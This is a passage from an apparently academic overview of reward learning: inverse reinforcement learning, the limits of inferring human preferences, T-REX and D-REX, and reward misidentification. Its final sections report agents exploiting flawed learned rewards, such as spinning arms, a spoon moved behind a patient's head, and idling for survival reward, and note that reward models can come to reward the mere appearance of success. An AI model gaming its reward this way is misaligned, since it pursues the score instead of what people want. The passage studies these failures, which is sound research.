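so a run whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. Training looks for the reward that makes the recorded runs most probable. A later version of the method handles environments with chance events.

Suppose a person has cake at eight lunches out of ten and salad at the other two. Each run is a single choice, so the formula reduces to the one Christiano and colleagues used for pairs of clips. In the best fit, exp(gap) = 8/2, so the reward for cake is 1.39 higher than the reward for salad. The all-zero reward predicts an even split and fits worse, with an average log loss of 0.69 per lunch instead of 0.50. Skalse and Abate's results imply that if the demonstrator does choose this way, the learned reward ranks all policies in that environment correctly.

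The formula describes a nearly optimal demonstrator, who makes random mistakes but makes serious ones less often than minor ones. Researchers call this noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. But suppose a person on a diet wants the salad and gives in to the cake eight times out of ten. The method infers a preference for cake, and recording more lunches only increases its confidence in the wrong answer. Random mistakes in both directions would shrink the estimated gap between the two options, but the method interprets a mistake the person keeps making as a goal.

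Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a simulated person on a small grid of ice with holes and two rewards, one at the top and one at the bottom. The person looks at most four moves ahead, notices only the bottom reward and walks towards it. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one, although the person never considered the top one. Chan and colleagues simulated several biases, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and loss aversion. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could lead to worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the learner's initial guess.

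Real people also make consistent mistakes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the game Lunar Lander, in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner has to infer where the pad is. They recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed these players were good pilots would tend to place the pad too close to the crash.

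### Separating what people want from how they choose

A natural remedy is to infer the person's biases along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can never do this. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Behaviour is the product of a planner and a reward. The planner *p* turns a reward R into a policy, p(R) = π, and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias.
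2. Observation can reveal the policy at most. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so further data would add nothing.
3. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into π.
4. Simplicity does not single out the true pair.
5. The observer therefore has to add a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

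To see why the third premise holds, take a person who now chooses cake over salad at every lunch. Three different pairs explain this perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the food with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the food with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

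Someone who wanted to help this person should bring cake in the first case, salad in the second, and either one in the third. Observing more lunches cannot show which case is true, because all three pairs predict cake every time. Asking the person cannot show it either, because an answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could produce the wrong one.

The fourth premise is the surprising one, since scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Given any pair that fits, a program can compute the policy π by running the planner on the reward. A few more instructions then turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "follow π whatever the reward is". Another such pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever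 action π takes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always chooses the largest immediate reward. These degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The anti-rational version of the true pair needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

The true pair is probably much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to reproduce such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann present the greater complexity of the true pair as a conjecture, supported by examples but not proved. Their claim about opposite goals does not depend on it. The whole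 argument does depend on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true pair is a single symbol.

Without an assumption about the planner, the possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy an agent follows, there is a possible reward under which it falls short by at least half of the largest shortfall any policy could have. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Here the extra premise could be an ordinary one, such as "people usually choose the food they want".

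### How accurate does the assumption have to be?

One reply is to learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using demonstrations from many similar tasks. The argument still applies, because their method relies on assumptions consistent with it: either the planner is close to noisily rational, or the learner already knows the true reward in some of the tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Chan and colleagues report that the method had only a very limited advantage over assuming noisy rationality. Shah's team attributed this to the brittleness of the neural network used to model the planner.

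However, partial knowledge of the bias may be enough. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner given the type of the person's bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner that modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula also did better.

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one if the learner models the bias correctly. They simulated a car joining a lane under four possible rewards, which differed in, for example, how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as for guessing among four options (1.386). With a driver who planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, which is equivalent to narrowing four options down to two. The short-sighted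 driver would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, which helped the learner infer the reward.

Hong and colleagues asked how much a small error in the model of the person matters. They prove a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the reward is the distance between the inferred and true values of its parameters, such as the position of the landing pad. The error in the model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the person's real choices and the choices the model predicts. Halving the model's error halves the bound on the reward error.

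The bound holds if exactly one reward fits the data best and the person's choices respond to the reward in a regular way, which the constant *c* measures. Roughly, the second condition means that if raising a parameter of the reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action likely again. For instance, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this condition, because moving up is best when a parameter is low or high but not when it is in between.

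Hong and colleagues also show that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings, they can describe a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half of the largest possible value. This person is unusually likely to take precisely the recorded actions, but only if they have that particular reward. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, since the bias would have to fall on exactly the actions that happened to be in the data.

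In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small errors in the learner's model of the human caused only small errors in the inferred reward. For Lunar Lander, they cloned a single policy from ten players' recordings and treated it as the true human. As they gradually changed the learner's model from a near-optimal pilot to this policy, the error in the landing pad's inferred position shrank. Experiments on a grid gave similar results with simulated people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over chance events. But in each experiment the learner had to infer only one number, either the pad's position or the size of the reward at the goal. This design excluded shaped rewards, all-zero rewards and opposite goals as possible answers.

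Skalse and Abate get much more negative results because they consider far larger sets of rewards. Their 2022 paper proves that a learner that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator can tolerate no deviation from that assumption. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate some deviation. It still infers a reward with the right best policy if the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. The dieter, who chooses cake at eight lunches out of ten, does not meet the first condition.

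None of the standard models can guarantee a good result if the learner has the wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions affect the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) show that even a tiny error can be enough. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of 0.5, which is typical of unrelated rewards.

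The three-state example shows how this can happen. If s₁ has a potential of −300 instead of 10, the step into s₁ gives a reward of −270 and the step out of it gives 308. At a discount factor of 0.9, the route through s₁ is still worth 7.2, so a person with this reward takes it. At 0.89, the same route is worth only 4.1, less than the 5 for going directly. A learner that assumed 0.89 would therefore rule out the person's true reward.

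A similar problem arises when the learner is wrong about the environment. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so the person behaves the same way under either. On a grid that is not slippery, going right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

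These are worst cases, and a reward with entries of −270 and 308 looks contrived when the choice is otherwise between 5 and 7.2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single bad pair of rewards can defeat a guarantee in their framework, even if most rewards cause no trouble. Restricting the candidates to simple or sparse rewards might restore the guarantee, but only if the designer is right that the true reward is among them. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits best, which is false in most real problems. The two sets of results are compatible. Small errors in the model of a person tend to be harmless if the designer has already narrowed the possible goals to a few sensible ones, but otherwise there is no guarantee that they will be.

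Other researchers make the assumption about mistakes part of the problem. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared level of suboptimality. Each declaration excludes the rewards under which that demonstrator would have done worse than stated, and the method keeps only the rewards consistent with every declaration. More data can only shrink this set. One of their guarantees holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that together they cover enough situations and someone can supply the declared levels.

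### Averaging the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, take the average of all the rewards that fit the demonstrated behaviour, which they call the centroid. They want an agent that does reasonably well in a new environment whichever of those rewards is the true one. Because returns are sums of rewards, the policy that does best under the average reward also has the smallest average shortfall across the candidates.

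The set of rewards that fit is unbounded, so averaging over them requires a prior, which sets how much weight each reward gets. An earlier prior gave equal weight to every reward function whose values all lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can make some policies more likely than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They instead limit how large the best policy's expected returns can be and how much departing from that policy can reduce them. For an expert who always acts optimally, they adjust these limits so that every deterministic policy is optimal under an equal volume of rewards.

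The resulting average has a simple formula. If the expert is optimal, each action the expert took in a visited state gets a reward of 1, and every other action in that state gets 0. In states the expert never visited, all actions get the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. For a noisy expert of the maximum-entropy kind, the formula is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

where π is the expert's policy. A driver who takes the correct turn at a junction 90% of the time gives that turn a reward of −0.11 and the wrong turn a reward of −2.30. These are the log losses from behavioural cloning with the sign reversed.

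In the states the expert visited, the average reward for an optimal expert is also the same as one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate rewards, which gives 1 for doing whatever the person did. This is because the prior gives a policy that wanders in circles as much weight as one that heads for the exit, so it doesn't favour a purpose behind the expert's actions. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the agent tried to replay the expert's actions in a new grid environment where the arrow actions had reversed effects. Replaying them may be a sensible default when nothing else is known, and in the original environment the policy is provably optimal under the expert's true reward if the assumed model of the expert is right. But if the expert makes a mistake and the learner assumes there are none, the mistake also earns a reward of 1.

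### Does the impossibility result matter in practice?

Practical methods disregard the anti-rational diner. Even a weak assumption, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, excludes both the anti-rational planner and the indifferent one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and irrationality, and conclude that people must already share such assumptions. Their result is therefore no reason to expect inverse reinforcement learning to fail on a well-defined task.

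The result matters more when several reasonable assumptions lead to different answers. One observer might think that the dieter prefers cake, and another that the dieter prefers salad but lacks willpower. Both explanations are plausible and predict the same lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A learner cannot simply adopt people's own view of their mistakes if that view depends on how someone phrases the question.

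This also makes the methods hard to test. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because researchers can score an inferred reward only if they know the true one. If researchers asked real people what they wanted, they would have to assume something about how the answers relate to what those people want. Hong and colleagues' experiment with real players avoided this problem because the game fixed the goal. Such tests provide evidence about tasks with a known goal, but much less about people's values in general.

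This may not matter for a robot that has to stack bricks. Skalse and Abate note that when the purpose is imitation, the learned reward need not match the demonstrator's intentions as long as it helps the agent do the task. The risk is greater when designers want to find out what people value and have an agent act on it. Preference comparisons do not remove that risk, because the Bradley-Terry formula applies the assumption of noisy rationality to a choice between two clips. If evaluators consistently prefer the clip that merely looks successful, the reward model learns to reward the appearance of success.

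## Can a learner do better than its teacher?

Imitation learning aims to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that an imitating agent is therefore not generally meant to outperform its expert. But it sometimes can, by averaging out mistakes that demonstrators make at random. If somebody ranks the demonstrations, the agent can also learn what makes one better than another and extrapolate to behaviour better than any of them.

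### Averaging out random mistakes

An agent cloned from a driver who takes the correct turn 90% of the time would turn correctly every time if it always took the most probable action. On a route with ten such junctions, this would raise its chance of making no wrong turn from 35% to 100%. But if the driver goes wrong 60% of the time at one of the ten junctions, the agent would take the wrong turn there on every trip. The driver would still complete the route without a wrong turn on about 15% of trips.

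Language models have a setting for this called the temperature, τ. It changes each action's probability p(a) to

p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all the possible actions b. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, a split of 60% to 40% becomes 69% to 31%, and at 0.001 the model practically always takes the most probable action.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that if every expert contributes equally to the data in every situation, a model must use a lower temperature to outperform the best expert. A model that fits such data perfectly behaves like an expert picked at random for each decision, so its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. Lowering the temperature favors the most common choice, which is in effect a vote among the experts. If ten chess players each blunder in a different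 tenth of positions, nine of the ten play correctly in any given position, so the most common move is always right. Lowering the temperature can also improve on a single expert who plays perfectly apart from uniformly random mistakes.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three language models on the written records of chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated up to a certain level, which was 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models never received the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

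At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, but the 1500 model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied less in the datasets that included stronger players, which fits this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by 2.2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

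The correct answer can be the most common one without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, yet a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

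People often share misconceptions, and a vote preserves them. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do better than every individual expert if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers, for instance, write more about law than others do, so their correct answers can outnumber answers that repeat a popular misconception.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A vote can only choose among actions that somebody has demonstrated. Suppose a robot's three recorded runs cover 10, 20 and 30 metres. A cloned policy will cover similar distances, and a method that treats the demonstrator as near-optimal will infer a reward under which all three runs are good. But if somebody ranks the 30-metre run first and the 10-metre run last, a reward that rises with distance explains the ranking and implies that 100 metres would be better still.

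Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into an algorithm called T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. For most of the Atari games they tried, it worked as follows:

1. Record 12 games and rank them from worst to best, which gives 66 pairs.
2. Cut a clip of 50 to 100 observations from each game in a pair, and label the clip from the higher-ranked game as the better one. Repeat this to get 6,000 labelled pairs of clips.
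3. Train a reward model on the labelled clips.
4. Freeze the reward model and train a new agent by reinforcement learning to maximise its output.

The third step uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and log loss that Christiano and colleagues used, which push the better clip's total predicted reward above the worse one's. Their evaluators kept comparing new clips while the agent trained, whereas T-REX needs no human input after the ranking. It doesn't need the demonstrator's actions either, because the reward model's only input is the screen, with the score and the number of lives hidden.

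Some of the labels are wrong, since a good game can contain a bad stretch. To limit these errors, the clip from the better game always starts at least as far into its game as the clip from the worse game. Otherwise the reward model might learn to score the opening of a good game above a late stage of a bad game that had got further. The rule also favours rewards that increase as the game progresses.

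The demonstrations in the main experiments came from partly trained reinforcement learning agents, not people, and Brown and colleagues ranked them by true score. In another experiment, paid workers compared pairs of demonstrations instead. The table shows the average true score over 30 games for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would have scored lower.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Correct human judgements | T-REX, human judgements |
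|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. It scored nothing in the eighth game, Hero, in which the player explores a maze, blows up walls and rescues people.

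Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the T-REX agent trained on the weakest set of demonstrations covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration in that set. With the strongest set, the agent covered 143.4 and the best demonstration covered 89.9, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199.1. T-REX failed on the four-legged Ant when the demonstrations were fairly good, covering 7.3 compared with 54.6 for the best of them.

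### Does the learned reward recognise better play?

To find out, Brown and colleagues collected additional runs, including some much better than any demonstration. They plotted each run's true return against the return the reward model predicted. If the points keep rising beyond the best demonstration, the reward model still ranks behaviour correctly there, so an agent can use it to improve. If the points level off, the reward model gives the agent no guidance, and if they fall, it rewards the agent for doing worse.

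The points kept rising in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The relationship was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero, and for the Ant robot.

In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won, which is a case of causal confusion. This probably happened because every demonstration was a loss. The first player to 21 points wins, so a 21–0 defeat lasts 21 points, while a closer 21–15 defeat lasts 36. Longer demonstrations therefore tended to be better. But a 21–0 victory also lasts only 21 points, so a reward for length gives it the same score as the worst possible defeat. The T-REX agent's average score of −2 was better than any demonstration, but was still a narrow loss.

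Q\*bert shows that a high score does not prove that the learned reward is accurate. The learned reward made poor predictions for play better than the demonstrations, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It repeatedly earned points by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, a method that none of the demonstrations showed. In a follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step. It learned nothing from demonstrations and still scored 17,074 on Q\*bert.

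A good plot is not conclusive either, because it covers only the runs the researchers collected. An agent that maximises the learned reward may behave in ways that none of those runs show.

### Human demonstrators and human judges

Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on recordings of novice players from a public dataset, again ranked by true score. It beat the best human demonstration in three of five games: Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored lower in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Like Hero, both games require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several objectives.

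For the human judgements in the table, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of the agents' games and chose the better one. Six people judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer, leaving out ties and pairs where it was "not sure". T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The accuracy of the judgements does not fully explain where T-REX succeeded, because it did well on Beam Rider with 63% correct and badly on Pong with 80%. In a more controlled test on Hopper, the one-legged robot, the researchers swapped neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking, and T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs.

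Ranking 12 games takes at most 66 comparisons. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues used thousands of comparisons, along with demonstrations, to reach superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro.

Later tests of T-REX have had mixed results. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) gradually removed the best demonstrations from the training data. T-REX did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah and continued to beat the best remaining demonstrations on a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. On the other tasks, the paper's own method, MinSubFI, tended to do better as the demonstrations got worse. MinSubFI also learned from human demonstrations of the game Lunar Lander, which the other imitation methods tested apparently could not do.

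### Making a ranking by adding noise

A ranking can be made without a judge. In one version of their T-REX experiments on robots, Brown and colleagues ranked an agent's runs by when they occurred in its training, assuming that later runs were better. On most of the robot tasks, this worked about as well as the true ranking.

The follow-up paper introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which needs only unranked demonstrations. Brown and colleagues clone a policy from the demonstrations. They then run the clone at several noise levels, replacing a fraction ε of its actions with random ones, and rank the runs with less noise above those with more. The rest is the same as in T-REX.

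Suppose the clone takes the best action 80% of the time and a random action is almost never the best. The share of best actions falls to 60% when ε is 25%, to 40% when ε is 50%, and to nearly zero when ε is 100%. The reward model can then learn which features of good play disappear as the noise increases. It gives little weight to features that are equally common at every noise level, such as the background colour. In the tasks that Brown and colleagues tested, scores fell almost steadily as they added noise.

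D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. As before, the demonstrators were partly trained agents, and the reported scores came from the best of three training runs. D-REX scored 7,220 against 2,216 in Beam Rider and 95 against 59 in Breakout. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5, while the best demonstration won by 14 points. Averaging out mistakes cannot explain most of these gains, since the plain clones beat the demonstrator's average score in only three of the nine tasks.

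However, some of the successes are weak evidence that the learned reward helped. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the agent that received a reward of 1 for every step also beat the best demonstration. Enduro and Seaquest are stronger evidence, because an agent can keep those games going indefinitely by doing nothing. The constant reward therefore produced scores of 0 and 1, while D-REX scored 248 and 801.

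D-REX had a similar problem. Its reward model often gave a small positive reward for just staying alive, so the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it instead of playing. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues added recordings in which the player did nothing and ranked them last. They acknowledge that this gave the learner some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing might be the best choice in very risky situations.

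*Imitating the Imperfect* points out that D-REX's central assumption, that more noise always means worse behaviour, may not hold in more complex tasks. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) describes a method that estimates the relationship between noise and performance instead of assuming it. On three robot tasks, this method outperformed D-REX by 87.5% on average.

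Long contests between opponents cause another difficulty. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) studied a game of capture-the-flag between teams of two boats. Like T-REX, D-REX takes the clip it labels better from the same point in the game as the other clip, or later, so it tends to treat later moments as better, which is wrong when the team is losing. If two noisy games both end in heavy defeat, D-REX can label the end of one as better than the start of the other, when the score was still level.

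Crowley and colleagues' method compares whole games and discards pairs in which the noise ranking contradicts the score or the result. It also trains the reward model to value the start of any game below the end of a won game and above the end of a lost one. The resulting reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when its opponents did, while the D-REX reward showed no clear pattern. But the researchers did not train an agent on this reward, so they did not show that an agent could use it to outplay the demonstrators. The real boats they tested on the Charles River in Boston used a cloned policy instead, and had one win, one loss and one draw.

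### What does the learner need besides demonstrations?

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove that a learner will beat its demonstrator on average if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

The returns on the left are true returns. On the right, e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d measures how far the new agent's behaviour is from that of the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last term is 200e. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the best possible return is at most 100. An error of 0.05 in the learned reward adds 10 to the right-hand side, so the guarantee applies only if the demonstrator falls more than 10 short of the best possible return. The closer the demonstrator is to the best possible return, the more accurate the learned reward must be for the guarantee to apply. Designers cannot check the condition without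 knowing the true reward, and a learner may beat its demonstrator even when the condition does not hold.

Rankings reduce the error in the learned reward. Each comparison rules out every reward that puts the two runs in the wrong order, as well as the all-zero reward, which scores them equally. Brown and colleagues calculate that a random comparison would rule out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven would rule out more than 99% of them. They concede that nobody can draw comparisons at random in practice.

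A ranking also states which behaviour is better, the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot come from observation alone. D-REX instead assumes that the demonstrators do better than chance, but this assumption does not reveal a mistake that they make consistently. If a driver always takes the same wrong turn, adding noise makes that turn less common, so D-REX may treat the turn as part of good driving.

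Unlike plain cloning, both algorithms also need an environment in which the new agent can practise. The Atari agents trained for 50 million frames.

Rankings are of little use when the demonstrators are equally good at different things. Kim and colleagues, who replace the ranking with a declared level of suboptimality for each demonstrator, tested such a case on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the learned one, so a smaller shortfall meant a better reward. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method. They also prove that a ranking-based method can keep a fixed error in some cases where their own method's error can be made as small as desired.

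In other cases, the teacher is competent but cannot physically show the best behaviour, perhaps because the controls are too limited. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) proposes ignoring the actions in the demonstrations and using the states to learn how close each one is to the goal. The robot can then look for a faster way to make progress. The demonstrations must still head for the goal, even if they take a slow route.

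The method in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines imitation with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. It outperformed its experts in tests, but the paper acknowledges that this was partly because the chosen tasks reward seeking novelty. Video games often do, since reaching a new screen tends to earn points. In a task such as driving the same route safely every day, the bonus could lead the agent away from what the designer wants.

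## Why do agents exploit learned rewards?

An agent can outperform its teachers only by doing things that nobody demonstrated, so its learned reward has to score behaviour that was not in the data. Where the score is too high, the agent's search for reward leads it to the mistake. This happens in four steps:

1. People compare or rank a limited sample of behaviour, and training fits a reward model to their judgements.
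2. The reward model becomes accurate on behaviour like the sample. On anything else, its output may be too high or too low.
3. Reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest score. It passes over behaviour that the reward model underrates and finds behaviour that it overrates.
4. The agent's behaviour moves away from the sample, into situations where the reward model's past accuracy is no guide.

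An agent can exploit a learned reward even when the reward model's errors are unbiased. Suppose the best familiar behaviour is worth 2, and the reward model scores it correctly. There are also 1,000 unfamiliar behaviours, all worth 0, and the model's errors on them average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these errors is typically about 3.2, so an agent that searches all 1,000 behaviours will choose a worthless one over the good one. An agent that tried only ten would typically find a highest score of about 1.5 and keep to the good behaviour.

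### The spoon behind the head

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) describes a clear case of an agent exploiting a learned reward, in a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the training data, the spoon was in front of the patient's face. The table compares two measures of the spoon's distance from the mouth, using made-up positions. The signed distance is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it.

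| Position of the spoon | Distance (cm) | Signed distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | 20 | 20 |
| 5 cm in front of the mouth | 5 | 5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm behind the mouth, past the head | 30 | −30 |

Rewarding a small distance and rewarding a small signed distance rank only the fourth position differently. That position is behind the head, where the signed distance is negative, so it has the largest distance of the four but the smallest signed distance. The reward model learned something close to the signed distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Held-out comparisons could not reveal the error because the spoon was usually in front of the face in those runs too.

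Tien and colleagues studied two other tasks in the same way. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to move its tip to a target, and in Itch Scratching, a robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. The researchers generated the data by replacing between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones, as D-REX does. They compared every pair of the 324 runs, 52,326 pairs in total, and used the true reward to pick each winner, so every judgement was correct. They then trained a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for a million steps. The results are averages over three training runs.

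| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the agent trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of an agent trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward collected by the agent trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward collected by the agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

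In the last two rows, the agents trained on the learned reward collected more of it than the agents that were good at the task. Reinforcement learning therefore worked, and the fault lay in the reward. Tien and colleagues named this failure reward misidentification.

In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target. But in the training data, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher true reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The agent spun so much faster than anything in the data that, even with this small weight, speed outweighed everything else in the predicted reward.

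More data helped the feeding robot, which succeeded in 5.7% of runs with 780 comparisons, 43.7% with 7,140, and 60.3% with 52,326. In Itch Scratching, the success rate never rose above 1.3%. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, the problem appeared only with the smallest dataset. With more comparisons, the learned reward rated a good runner at least about as highly as the agent trained on it. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

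Researchers now routinely distinguish a reward model's accuracy from the performance of the policy trained with it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats the distinction as well established.

### What makes misidentification more likely

The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied at the joints. The reward model also received joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. When Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs, the agent did much better, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help the feeding robot, because the input that caused its reward model's errors was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needed.

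Mistaken or missing judgements also harmed agents in ways that were not reflected in the reward models' accuracy. In one experiment, a simulated judge chose between runs with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Another judge made no mistakes but skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. In both cases the reward model's held-out accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge who labelled every pair, but the resulting agents did far worse. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse agents than others with 98.5%.

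Missing information reduced performance even more. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, an agent trained with a reward model given all the relevant information succeeded in 97.3% of runs. When the researchers hid the information about the food, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Another agent that could not observe the food, but trained on the true reward, succeeded in 99.0% of runs. The failure therefore came from the reward model, since the policy could do the task without that information.

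In Itch Scratching, the reward model's inputs in principle contained enough information to identify a scratch. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The model never learned this combination from the raw positions and forces, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that indicated whether a scratch had happened.

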